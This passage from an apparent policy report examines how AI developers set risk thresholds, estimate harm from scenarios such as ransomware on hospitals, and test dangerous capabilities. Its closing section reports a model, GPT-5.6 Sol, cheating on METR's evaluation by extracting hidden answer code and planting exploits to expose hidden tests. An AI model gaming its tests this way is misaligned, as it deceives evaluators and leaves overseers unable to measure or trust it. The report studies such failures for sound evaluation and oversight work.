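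Equal shares are simple, but a developer with half of all users might object to getting only a tenth of the allowance. Shares based on number of users would suit large companies and leave very little for a newcomer. Under either method, new entrants can push the total over the limit unless part of the allowance is held in reserve or everyone's share is cut. For example, if two more developers each take 1 in 100,000, the total rises from 10 to 12 in 100,000.

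A company cannot keep the industry's total risk at an acceptable level on its own because it does not control its competitors' risks. A voluntary standard could state a maximum level of risk for each developer, but it would apply only to the developers that adopt it.

### Marginal risk and the drifting baseline

Developers can avoid some of these difficulties by judging only marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to a baseline. Koessler and colleagues generally prefer this for harms that already exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, but not for new ones, such as a model escaping human control. They also say developers should state the increase in absolute terms. A 5% rise means 5,000 more deaths a year if the harm already kills 100,000 people a year, but only one more if it kills 20.

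Comparing each model only with the one before it can hide a large cumulative increase in risk. Suppose a developer allows each model to be at most 10% riskier than its predecessor. If six successive releases each use the full allowance, they all meet the criterion, but the sixth is 1.1^6 = 1.77 times as risky as the original model. If the developer had compared every release with the original instead, the second would have failed, at 21% above the baseline.

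Ziosi and colleagues warn of this "boiling frog" dynamic. Competition can also produce it. If two developers alternate releases, and each allows 10% more risk than the other's latest model, the allowed risk rises by the same 77% after three releases each.

European transport regulation has a stricter rule, known by its French acronym GAMAB, under which a new system may bring no more risk than the existing state of the art. This would stop risk from rising from one model to the next, but the total risk could still grow with the number of models. Developers also disagree about whether to count the models they expect from competitors. A company could argue that its model adds almost no risk because a rival will soon release an equally dangerous one, and the rival could argue the same.

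### Tiers and forecasts in the EU Code

The Code of Practice combines several of these forms. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, Measure 4.1 requires signatories to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk based on what a model can do. Signatories may also base tiers on the model's tendencies or on estimates of risk. At least one tier must lie above the level the model has reached, so the company always has a plan for a more capable model. Signatories can use other criteria where tiers are unsuitable, but not for the four risks the Code names, which include cyber offence and loss of control.

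The company must then explain how it uses the tiers to judge each risk and the overall risk, and why the result is acceptable. It must include a safety margin, because the model might become more capable after the assessment, the testers might not have brought out its full ability, or users might get around the safeguards. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may go ahead with development, release or use only if it finds the risks acceptable. If it does not find them acceptable, or expects that it soon will not, it must restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

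The Code still leaves each signatory to decide how much risk it will accept. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, acknowledges this but argues that setting the tiers beforehand prevents a company from adjusting its tolerance just before a release. That seems too optimistic, because a signatory can update its framework even after the tests if it explains the change in a changelog and sends the new version to the AI Office within five business days. These requirements make it hard to change a criterion quietly, but a company with a plausible reason can still do so.

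For each risk with tiers, signatories must also estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest tier that any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on forecasts they make with other developers, but they must state their assumptions and uncertainties. The signatories discussed this requirement in March 2026.

A forecast is useful if it leaves enough time to prepare. Suppose a developer estimates a 10% chance that its model will pass the next cyber tier by March 2027 and a 50% chance by June 2027, and needs eight months to build the safeguards for that tier. If it starts in October 2026, it will finish in June, with a 50% chance that the model passes the tier before the safeguards are ready. If it starts in July 2026, it will finish in March, and that chance falls to 10%.

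An auditor cannot check a forecast when the company makes it, but can later compare it with what happened. A developer whose models repeatedly pass tiers earlier than it predicted should start work on safeguards sooner. The Code also asks signatories to use best efforts to gather information for their forecasts by monitoring models after release. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that on 17 July the AI Office discussed with signatories how information on real-world use could support their risk assessments.

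### Thresholds at three companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind base their frameworks on capability but define their levels differently. Anthropic describes particular dangerous abilities and uses. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for each of three risk categories, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses Critical Capability Levels.

| Company and version | Thresholds | What follows |
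|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Significant help with known types of chemical or biological weapon for people with basic technical training; replacing scarce experts in the development of novel ones; models in high-stakes settings that could carry out sabotage; automated research in key fields | The company applies its own planned safeguards. It separately recommends that all developers make a strong argument that the harm in question is unlikely or will not become significantly more likely |
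| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | High: could amplify existing routes to severe harm. Critical: could open unprecedented new routes | At High, safeguards before release. At Critical, safeguards during development as well |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose severe risks without further safeguards; since April 2026 also Tracked Capability Levels in certain fields | The company prepares safeguards in advance and applies them when a model reaches a critical level |

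None of these thresholds gives a yearly probability of harm, and they leave much to judgement. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a Critical model as one that, given suitable tools and access, can discover new flaws and work out attacks on "many well-protected systems" without step-by-step human guidance. Auditors could easily disagree about how many systems count as "many".

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is more precise, and it can be met in two ways. The first is for models to be able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The second is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because of automation, so that two years of normal progress happen in one. If normal progress multiplies effective computing power by 9 each year, progress at double speed would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9). An auditor could check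 the arithmetic, but deciding how much of the acceleration came from automation would take judgement.

The frameworks are also changing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the company would revise its framework. OpenAI was still using the existing levels in November, when it rated another model, GPT-6 Cyber, as Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest version of that company's framework, welcomes the tracked levels but criticises the continued reliance on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

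Anthropic has made the largest change. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company's first policy set out the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, and that the company promised to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that the total risk depends on every developer, so if the careful ones pause, the least careful will set the pace of development. The argument is serious, but any developer can make it, and if they all do, their limits will not constrain any of them. Anthropic partly addresses this problem with commitments that apply when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

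### The dispute over numerical limits

Supporters of numerical limits argue that these limits tie safeguards to harm. A company that uses only capability thresholds might spend $50 million a year guarding against a risk of 1 in a million and nothing on an equally severe risk of 1 in 1,000, because nobody has compared the two. A limit on harm also leaves developers free to find better or cheaper safeguards, so standard-setters do not have to rewrite it whenever safeguards improve.

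Critics reply that nobody can justify the numbers. There are few past incidents, and the worst harms would be rare. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, but governments have the intelligence about possible attackers. Suppose the limit is 20 in a million a year, and five experts estimate the risk at 1, 3, 10, 50 and 200 in a million. The median estimate, 10, is within the limit, but the mean, about 53, is far above it. Whether the model passes depends on which average the company uses, and a company that wants to release it will prefer the median.

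The critics are right that risk estimates are unreliable, but setting a capability threshold also requires a judgement about risk. A company that sets its threshold at 60 tasks rather than 80 has judged the risk at 60, even if it has not written that judgement down. As a compromise, Koessler and colleagues propose that companies use numerical risk limits to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the thresholds. An estimate above the limit could oblige the company to inform its board or a regulator, or to run more tests, without automatically blocking the release. Until the estimates improve, this seems the most sensible way to use them, because companies would have to state their assumptions but would not have to base the decision on a doubtful figure alone.

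### The dispute over who sets the limit

Developers now mostly set their own risk limits. They know their models best, but they also earn the revenue from a release, while other people bear most of the harm. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set the limits. Regulators can set one limit for every company in their jurisdiction and divide the total acceptable risk among them. But a model released in one country can harm people in another, who had no say in choosing that country's regulator.

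Anthropic's policy suggests that third parties should decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are good enough. It supports harmonising rules across countries, and suggests that standards organisations and auditors could do some of this work voluntarily in the meantime. But a standards committee may include employees of the developers, and an auditor that sets the limit would later be checking a company against a limit the auditor itself chose. Ziosi and colleagues review research that proposes input from the public, for example through panels of different stakeholders. Such panels seem well suited to deciding which harms matter most, but perhaps less suited to choosing between numerical limits such as 10^-5 and 10^-6.

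Whoever sets the limit also needs a method for choosing it. Regulators have looked at the risks people already accept, such as those of driving, or have weighed costs against benefits, but most appear to have copied other industries or countries. Shipping regulators copied aviation's ratio of benefits to deaths, using company revenue as the measure of benefit. For AI, revenue would miss much of the benefit of a scientific discovery that anyone can use.

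### What a standard can require in the meantime

A standard can require developers to commit to an acceptable level of risk without setting that level itself. A hypothetical clause might read: "Before the first test that will inform a release decision, the developer shall record its acceptance criterion for each risk. If it later changes a criterion, it shall record the reason and the test results it already had." An auditor could check compliance using the dates in the developer's files.

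The standard could also require developers to record:

- the harm, period and places that each criterion covers;
- the estimated risk at each capability threshold, as a range if necessary, with the reasoning behind it;
- the size of the safety margin and the uncertainties it is meant to cover;
- any marginal risk in absolute terms, compared both with the previous model and with a baseline that stays fixed.

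Under the last requirement, the developer whose risk grew by 10% with each release would have had to report the total increase of 77% as well as the latest 10%. If a regulator later set a numerical limit, the developer could use the same records to show whether its thresholds met that limit.

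## Estimating risk from scenarios

Risk modelling means describing the steps from a model's abilities to harm and estimating each one. A developer that has set a limit on harm, or wants to know whether its capability threshold is in the right place, needs to do this because a test score doesn't measure harm. If a model completes 64 of 100 hacking tasks, for example, the number of additional hospitals that will lose their patient records also depends on who the attackers are, how often they try and how well the hospitals defend themselves.

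Measure 3.3 of the EU Code of Practice tells signatories to do this with "state of the art" methods. Jackson, Raman and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts, point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) that the Code does not define these methods and that there is no consensus on what they are.

### A worked example

The following hypothetical estimate concerns ransomware, an attack in which criminals encrypt an organisation's files and demand money to restore them.

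1. The developer names the actor and the target. Here, groups of about ten experienced criminals attack regional hospitals, and together they make 100 attempts a year.
2. It breaks the path to harm into stages. The attackers must enter the network, take over an administrator's account, and encrypt the records and backups before anyone stops them.
3. It estimates each stage without the model. The chance of entry is 0.2, the chance of takeover after entry is 0.1, and the chance of encryption after takeover is 0.05.
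4. It estimates each stage with the model. Tests show that the model is good at gaining administrator rights, and experts judge that it would double the chance of takeover to 0.2.
5. It combines the figures. Without the model there are 100 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.1 successful attacks a year, or one every ten years. With the model there are 0.2, or one every five years. If each attack costs $50 million, the expected damage rises from $5 million to $10 million a year.
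6. It states how uncertain the result is.

The fourth step is the weakest because there is no formula for working out from a test score whether a model doubles the chance of takeover. The best evidence would come from an experiment comparing people who attempt the stage with the model and people who attempt it without. Such experiments are expensive, and a developer is unlikely to be able to recruit a state's intelligence service to take part, so developers mostly have to rely on expert judgement.

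A model can also help attackers at several stages at once. If it raised the number of attempts and all three probabilities by 50%, the rate of successful attacks would rise to about five times the original rate (1.5^4). No single test result would look alarming, which is a good reason to estimate risk across the whole path.

### The methods and what they need

An event tree starts with a triggering event and branches wherever something can succeed or fail. In the hospital example, 1,000 attempts would lead to 200 entries, 20 takeovers and one successful encryption. The developer needs to know how often the triggering event happens and the probability of each branch given the events before it. The tree also shows the 180 entries that go no further, which may still cost the hospitals money.

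Like a fishbone diagram, a fault tree works back from the harm to its causes, but it also joins them with AND or OR. Suppose attackers can enter with a stolen password (probability 0.12) or through a software flaw (0.09). If the two are independent and the attackers can try both, the chance that at least one works is 0.12 + 0.09 − (0.12 × 0.09), or about 0.2. A model that doubles the chance of entry through a flaw raises the total only to about 0.28, because the chance of entry with a stolen password stays the same. The developer needs to know the probability of each basic cause and how the causes combine. Fault trees and event trees became established in nuclear safety after a large US study of reactor accidents in 1975.

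Structured expert elicitation provides estimates where records are scarce. In one version, the IDEA protocol, each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies between them. The experts then discuss their reasons and estimate again. The method needs precise questions, background data and experts who understand both AI and the field in question, and few people understand both. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's use of elicitation for power plants as a precedent.

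A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables in which arrows show what influences what. It can handle causes that several stages share. Suppose half the hospitals have weak defences, with a 0.18 chance of takeover and a 0.09 chance of encryption, while the other half have strong defences, with chances of 0.02 and 0.01. The averages are still 0.1 and 0.05, and multiplying them gives the same 0.1 attacks a year as before. But the attackers who succeed at takeover are mostly in weak hospitals, where encryption is easier too, so the correct figure is 0.16. The network needs a probability for every combination of influences on each variable. A variable with three yes-or-no influences needs 8 probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024.

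Monte Carlo simulation shows how uncertainty in the inputs affects the result. A computer picks a value for each input from its plausible range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The simulation requires a range for each input, the likelihood of different values within that range, and an assumption about which inputs tend to be high or low together.

### How wide the answer becomes

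Suppose each of the four factors in the hospital example (attempts, entry, takeover and encryption) could be three times higher or lower than its estimate. With the model, the central result is 0.2 successful attacks a year. If all four factors are at the bottom of their ranges, the result is 0.2 / 81 = 0.0025 attacks a year, or about one every 400 years. If all four are at the top, it is 0.2 × 81, or about 16 a year.

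The errors probably will not all be in the same direction. Suppose the experts are 90% sure that each factor lies within its threefold range, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The 90% range for the result is then about 0.02 to 1.8 attacks a year, or ninefold either way instead of 81-fold. The mean is about 0.5, well above the central 0.2, because very high values raise it more than very low values reduce it.

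This narrower range depends on the assumption of independence. Jackson and colleagues write that most current risk models make this assumption and that it is rarely justified. An AI model that is good at writing malware, for instance, is probably also good at helping it evade detection. If experts underestimate one of these abilities, they may well underestimate the other. Checking for such links quickly becomes laborious, since ten factors form 45 pairs.

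Estimates of how much a model changes the rate of successful attacks are often more reliable than estimates of the rate with or without the model. If experts think the model multiplies the chance of takeover by between one and four, it multiplies the rate of successful attacks by the same amount, provided the other factors stay the same. A developer may therefore be fairly sure that its model makes attacks more likely without knowing whether this means one more attack per decade or one more per year. Knowing the relative increase is often enough to choose between safeguards, but applying a limit on harm requires an estimate of the actual rate.

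### Attempts to model AI risk

The nuclear power and aerospace industries commonly use probabilistic risk assessment to trace the sequences of events that lead to an accident and estimate how likely and how severe they are. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) adapts this method for general-purpose AI systems. Assessors examine a system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and its affordances, then trace paths from these to harm and from harm back to its causes. They record their evidence and assumptions, and a workbook combines their estimates into a report card.

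The assessors place each risk in a broad band because there is too little accident data for exact probabilities. To find the likelihood, they multiply the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it and the chance that harm follows. If these are 1, 0.1 and 0.001, for example, the result is 1 in 10,000. Bands reflect how little anyone knows, but they can be too wide to show important changes. In the hospital example, a band from 0.1 to 1 attack a year would contain both the estimate with the model and the estimate without it.

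Campos and colleagues (2025) also draw on nuclear power and aviation, but their proposal, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, is an integrated framework for risk management as a whole. Campos and colleagues argue that developers should estimate risk because a developer that measures only capabilities cannot know how much its safeguards reduce risk, or whether they are sufficient.

SaferAI, a research organisation where Campos works, has published the most detailed estimates for cyber misuse. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by an amateur to espionage by a state. For each one, they multiplied the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker each year, the chance of success and the damage per successful attack. They divided the chance of success into steps using MITRE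 ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They drew their baseline without AI from police and government data, security companies, case studies and expert review.

To connect these factors to test scores, the researchers used two benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks). Cybench has 40 puzzles of the kind used in hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve a given task. When a new model solves a harder task, a developer can use these answers to look up the new estimate without asking the experts again.

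Estimating risk from scenarios takes a lot of work. The ransomware scenario for small and medium-sized companies had ten factors and five tasks per benchmark, so it could require 50 estimates from each expert. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, but only nine took part, and they covered only that scenario. For the other scenarios, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five different experts, and one human expert checked its estimates for implausible values.

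With the AI available in October 2025, the estimated risk was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and it rose most for phishing by amateurs. The estimates were higher still for a hypothetical model that could solve all the benchmark tasks. No single factor explained the increase across all scenarios.

There are good reasons to doubt the exact figures. Risk fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the mean. In the one scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts also estimated a much larger increase in total risk, in some cases more than ten times larger. One human expert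 gave a value a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. The risk models also leave out how defenders would respond and assume that attackers can get past any safeguards. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The estimates for "current" AI are also out of date, because they describe AI models from October 2025 and newer ones are more capable.

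*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to set thresholds for risk instead of capability, but does not propose a definitive threshold. Its example is phishing, where AI can help attackers write convincing messages, choose victims and send more messages, but can also help defenders. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is much broader. It surveyed 272 experts, who estimated how severe the harm from each risk would be over five years, in areas ranging from physical harm to privacy. A survey like this can help a developer decide which risks to model in detail, but it does not show at which stage of an attack a safeguard would help most.

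### Whether the numbers are falsely precise

The main objection to such estimates is that they make guesses look like measurements. A board that reads "0.2 attacks a year" may not realise that the true figure could be 0.02 or 2. More detail can make the problem worse. Participants in the 2026 workshop warned that a complicated model with poor data can give a false sense of accuracy, because its result may depend heavily on poorly supported assumptions.

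Supporters reply that release decisions, like capability thresholds, already rest on unstated numbers. Suppose a developer decides not to spend $2 million a year on a safeguard that would halve the number of ransomware attacks on hospitals, each of which causes $50 million in damage. A developer that gives full weight to damage to the public would make sense in deciding this only if it expected fewer than 0.08 attacks a year, because at that rate the safeguard would prevent 0.04 × $50 million = $2 million in damage a year, as much as it costs. Once the developer writes down its estimate of the attack rate, a hospital security expert can explain why it looks too low.

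Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, add that numerical predictions are easier to prove wrong than verbal ones. A developer has a clear reason to review its model if it predicts ten times as much damage and none appears, whereas almost any outcome will fit a prediction that risk will rise "significantly".

This works well for common crimes but much less well for rare catastrophes. The chance of seeing no attack in ten years is 37% if the true rate is 0.1 attacks a year and still 14% if it is 0.2, so ten years without an attack would not show which rate was right. Earlier stages offer more evidence. The hospital example implies about two takeovers a year without the model and four with it. Over five years, that is about 10 takeovers compared with 20, a difference that good records would probably reveal. For a biological attack, even the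 early stages may be too rare or too secret to count.

On balance, the objection is a good reason to report ranges and keep models simple, but not to avoid estimates. A developer that gives no number still has to make the decision, and outsiders have less to examine. A company could pick whichever figure in a wide range meets its limit, or choose the median over the mean for the same reason, so it should decide which figure to use before the tests. Jackson and colleagues suggest that thresholds may need conservative, upper-end estimates, while rougher or lower estimates may be enough for deciding which safeguards to build first.

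### What a standard can require now

A standard does not have to choose between event trees and Bayesian networks, or say how accurate an estimate must be. It can require the developer to leave a record that someone else can check. For each risk that it models, the developer could have to:

- describe its scenarios in writing, including the actor, the target and the stages, and explain why it left out other plausible scenarios;
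- state the assumptions and evidence behind each figure, and what new information would make it change the figure;
- give the auditor the experts' names, qualifications, financial interests and individual estimates, and identify any estimates that came from a language model;
- give a range for each factor and for the result, and explain how it dealt with factors that may rise or fall together;
- compare its estimates with real incidents, stage by stage where possible, and explain large differences.

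An auditor could check much of this without being able to predict cyberattacks. They could redo the arithmetic, check whether the developer had dropped an expert whose estimate was inconvenient, and ask why a range was so narrow. They could also test whether changing one assumption changed the conclusion. If the estimate passes the limit only when the errors are independent, the people deciding on the release should know that.

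The check against incidents will be incomplete because victims often keep attacks quiet, criminals do not publish their failures, and databases of software vulnerabilities usually do not record whether AI was involved. A developer that finds no matching incidents should have to say where it looked and how likely it was to find any that had occurred.

The standard should also specify when the developer must update its estimates. Workshop participants favoured updating after real changes, such as a much more capable model, a new kind of attack or a failed assumption, as well as on fixed dates. They also argued that an organisation that helps a developer build a risk model should not later audit it. Detailed scenarios could help attackers, so a developer could publish the main findings and show the rest only to the auditor and other trusted bodies.

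A standard cannot yet specify how many scenarios are enough, because nobody knows what share of the total risk a given set covers, even in cybersecurity, where the methods are most mature. If the scenarios in a risk model add up to 0.2 attacks a year but cover only a third of the total risk, the true total is 0.6. For now, the developer should have to present the sum of its scenarios as a lower bound unless it can show that the scenarios it left out add little.

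## Testing for dangerous capabilities

Estimating a model's risk requires knowing what it can do, which developers learn mainly through tests. Besides benchmarks, they use red-teaming, in which people try to get the model to help with something dangerous, and human uplift studies, which compare people who can use the model with people who cannot. The same model can score well or badly depending on how the testers set it up, so results can still vary a lot under a standard that names a test but doesn't specify the setup.

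Two existing documents contain much of what a testing clause needs. Appendix 3 of the EU Code, which the Future of Life Institute publishes online, sets requirements for the tests, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) covers how developers report them. Twenty-three experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies advised on STREAM's 28 criteria, which apply to benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities.

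| Point to fix | What the EU Code requires | What STREAM asks developers to report |
|---|---|---|
| What the test measures | State-of-the-art tests that suit the model and the risk, including some open-ended testing | The capability, the kind of attacker and misuse it matters for, and any scores that would show it is present or absent |
| Model version | Access for testers, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards | The exact version, the safeguards that were active, and any difference in ability from the released version |
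| Timing | Lighter tests during development, and a full assessment at least before the model goes on the market | The time allowed for interpreting results before release |
| Tools, budget and effort | At least what the relevant attackers could manage, and what expected use will involve | Prompts, tools, number of attempts, and limits on time and tokens |
| Human comparison | Uplift studies are among the suggested methods | Who took part, how the developer recruited them and how they scored, or why there is no comparison |
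| Testers | Qualified staff and, with some exceptions, independent outside evaluators | Who wrote the answer key and who or what graded the answers |

The Code requires a result to be accurate for the test setting, a fair guide to how the model behaves elsewhere, and reproducible by other researchers. STREAM has no such requirements, so a developer could run a poor test, describe it fully and still get full marks. A standard would therefore need requirements for both test quality and reporting.

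STREAM's advantage is that outsiders can apply it to a published report without the developer's help. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, all written before STREAM existed. Under STREAM, a developer may leave dangerous details out of its public report if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and that body confirms this in the report.

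### Which version to test, and when

A developer produces many versions of a model before release, and they can differ a lot in ability. Testing a version without safeguards shows what an attacker might get after finding a way around them. But removing safeguards can make a model worse at the tasks being tested. McCaslin and colleagues mention an OpenAI model that scored higher with its safeguards than without them on two chemical and biological tests. So it makes sense to test both versions and use the higher score.

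The Code requires lighter tests at "trigger points", which the developer can define by criteria such as training compute, stage of development or who has access. Suppose a developer runs a short hacking benchmark each time training compute doubles. The model completes 35 of 100 tasks at 10^25 operations and 48 at 2 × 10^25. If the trend continues, it will complete about 61 at 4 × 10^25, so a developer with a threshold of 60 should have its safeguards ready by then. Developers without a testing schedule could start from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a public-domain template that draws mainly on the Code.

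### Elicitation effort

Weak elicitation, or testing that fails to draw out a model's full abilities, can make a dangerous model look safe. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical model that scores 47.3% in the standard set-up but 63.7% when testers add scaffolding (software that helps a model plan and use tools), allow it more time and text, and take the best of five attempts. In another of their examples, a score below 60% counts as strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level skill at solving laboratory problems. If that limit applied here, the model's first score would count as strong evidence that it lacks this skill, but its second would not.

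The number of attempts alone can make a large difference. If a model solves a task on 20% of attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. The higher figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can easily tell whether an attempt worked and try again, but the lower figure matters more if a failed attempt would alert the victim or waste scarce material.

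Under the Code, testers must at least match the elicitation skills of the attackers in the risk scenario. This would be hard for an auditor to check, because nobody knows exactly what a criminal group could do. A more practical clause would require the developer to raise the token budget until the score stops rising. Suppose a model solves 40% of tasks with one million tokens per task, 49% with two million, 57% with four million and 64% with eight million. The last doubling still raised the score by seven points, so the developer cannot claim to have found the model's full ability.

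Developers already do some of this. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the practices that eight companies report with the Code's requirements. These practices include flexible token limits in cyber tests and results over five attempts in weapons tests. Testers should also record the wording of their prompts, including any description of the user. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports that researchers at the nonprofit lab Transluce found small differences in models' behaviour when they changed only the user's identity.

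### Intervals, repeated runs and zero successes

Suppose a model completes 64 of 100 hacking tasks and the threshold is 60%. If the tasks are a random sample of all similar tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the model's true success rate is about 55% to 73%, so the true rate could be on either side of the threshold. With 1,000 tasks and the same success rate, the interval would be about 61% to 67%, entirely above the threshold.

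A developer that claims its model is below the threshold should have to show that the upper end of the interval is below it too. With 100 tasks, the model could complete at most 50 and still qualify, because the interval for 51 extends past the 60% threshold. With 1,000 tasks, it could complete nearly 57%. This requirement would encourage developers to run larger tests, whereas comparing only the score with the threshold rewards a small test that happens to produce a low score.

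Models also give different answers to the same question, so their scores vary from run to run. If five runs score 58, 61, 64, 66 and 71, the mean is 64, but a developer that reported only one run could choose the 58. STREAM asks for the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty, and McCaslin and colleagues expect the mean and the maximum to be the most informative scores in most cases. Extra runs reduce the effect of chance in the model's answers, but they do not make up for too few tasks.

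A model that fails every attempt at a dangerous task during testing may still be able to do it occasionally. If a model succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that it fails in all of *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a success rate of 5% and 60 attempts, this is 0.95^60, or about 0.046. Sixty failures in 60 attempts therefore do not rule out a true success rate of almost 5% at 95% confidence. An attacker with a 5% chance of success per attempt who tried 100 times would almost certainly succeed at least once.

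As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after zero successes in *n* attempts is 3 / *n*. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 attempts, and showing 0.1% takes about 3,000. The attempts must be independent. If the 60 attempts are ten tries at each of six tasks, and the model always gets the same result on a given task, the testers have only six observations, and the upper limit is about 39%. A standard should therefore require developers to report the number of different tasks as well as the number of attempts.

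### Human baselines and the biology trial

A model's score of 70% on a biology test means little without knowing how people do on the same test. In an example from McCaslin and colleagues, experts average 62%, with a 95% interval of 51.7% to 72.3%. A model that scored 70% would beat the average, but its score would fall within the interval, so the developer could not confidently say that it was better than experts. Comparing a model with experts is useful if the concern is that it could replace a scarce specialist, but shows little about how much the model would help a novice.

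The largest study of AI help for novices in a laboratory is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Seventy-seven could use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet. Both groups worked on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

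Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting success by three-quarters or making it 2.6 times as likely. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

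There were signs of a modest benefit from AI. In the cell task, 68.8% of participants with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with AI was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

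The researchers had expected the cell task to be much harder for novices than it was. Without a control group, the 68.8% success rate among people with AI might have looked like alarming evidence of the models' capabilities, but most people without AI also succeeded.

The trial is good evidence that high benchmark scores did not translate into large gains for novices in mid-2025, but it is much weaker evidence about later models. Participants used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and got access to GPT-5 only in the last weeks. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task, and Hong and colleagues note that newer biology tools make fewer such errors. People may also get better at using AI. Of the participants with AI access, 40% never uploaded an image for the model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

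Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. Participants had some things easier than an attacker would, since the laboratory and materials were already there. But they worked alone, for eight weeks at most, and without software built to guide them. A developer that releases a model in 2027 should not be able to cite the trial as evidence that its model gives novices little help.

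The study's design is more useful as a guide for a standard than its result. The researchers registered the main measure in advance, and the people assessing samples did not know who had used AI. After the study, the researchers lowered the yield required in the virus task to a fifth of the original figure, but they did so before learning who was in which group, and they reported the change. A developer could not run an eight-week trial for every release, but it could run one occasionally to check whether its cheaper benchmarks had predicted the outcome.

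### Three readings of GPT-5.6 Sol

A test can also fail to give a usable answer because there is no agreed way to score it. In June 2026, the nonprofit research group METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to find its 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long people would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model itself can run. The test suite has over 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

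METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In other cases, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR got three very different results, depending on how it scored these attempts:

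| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Each way of handling attempts in which a model cheated has a flaw. Counting them as failures may understate the model's ability, because it might also have been able to solve the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do, although in a hacking test the exploit may itself be evidence of a dangerous skill. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

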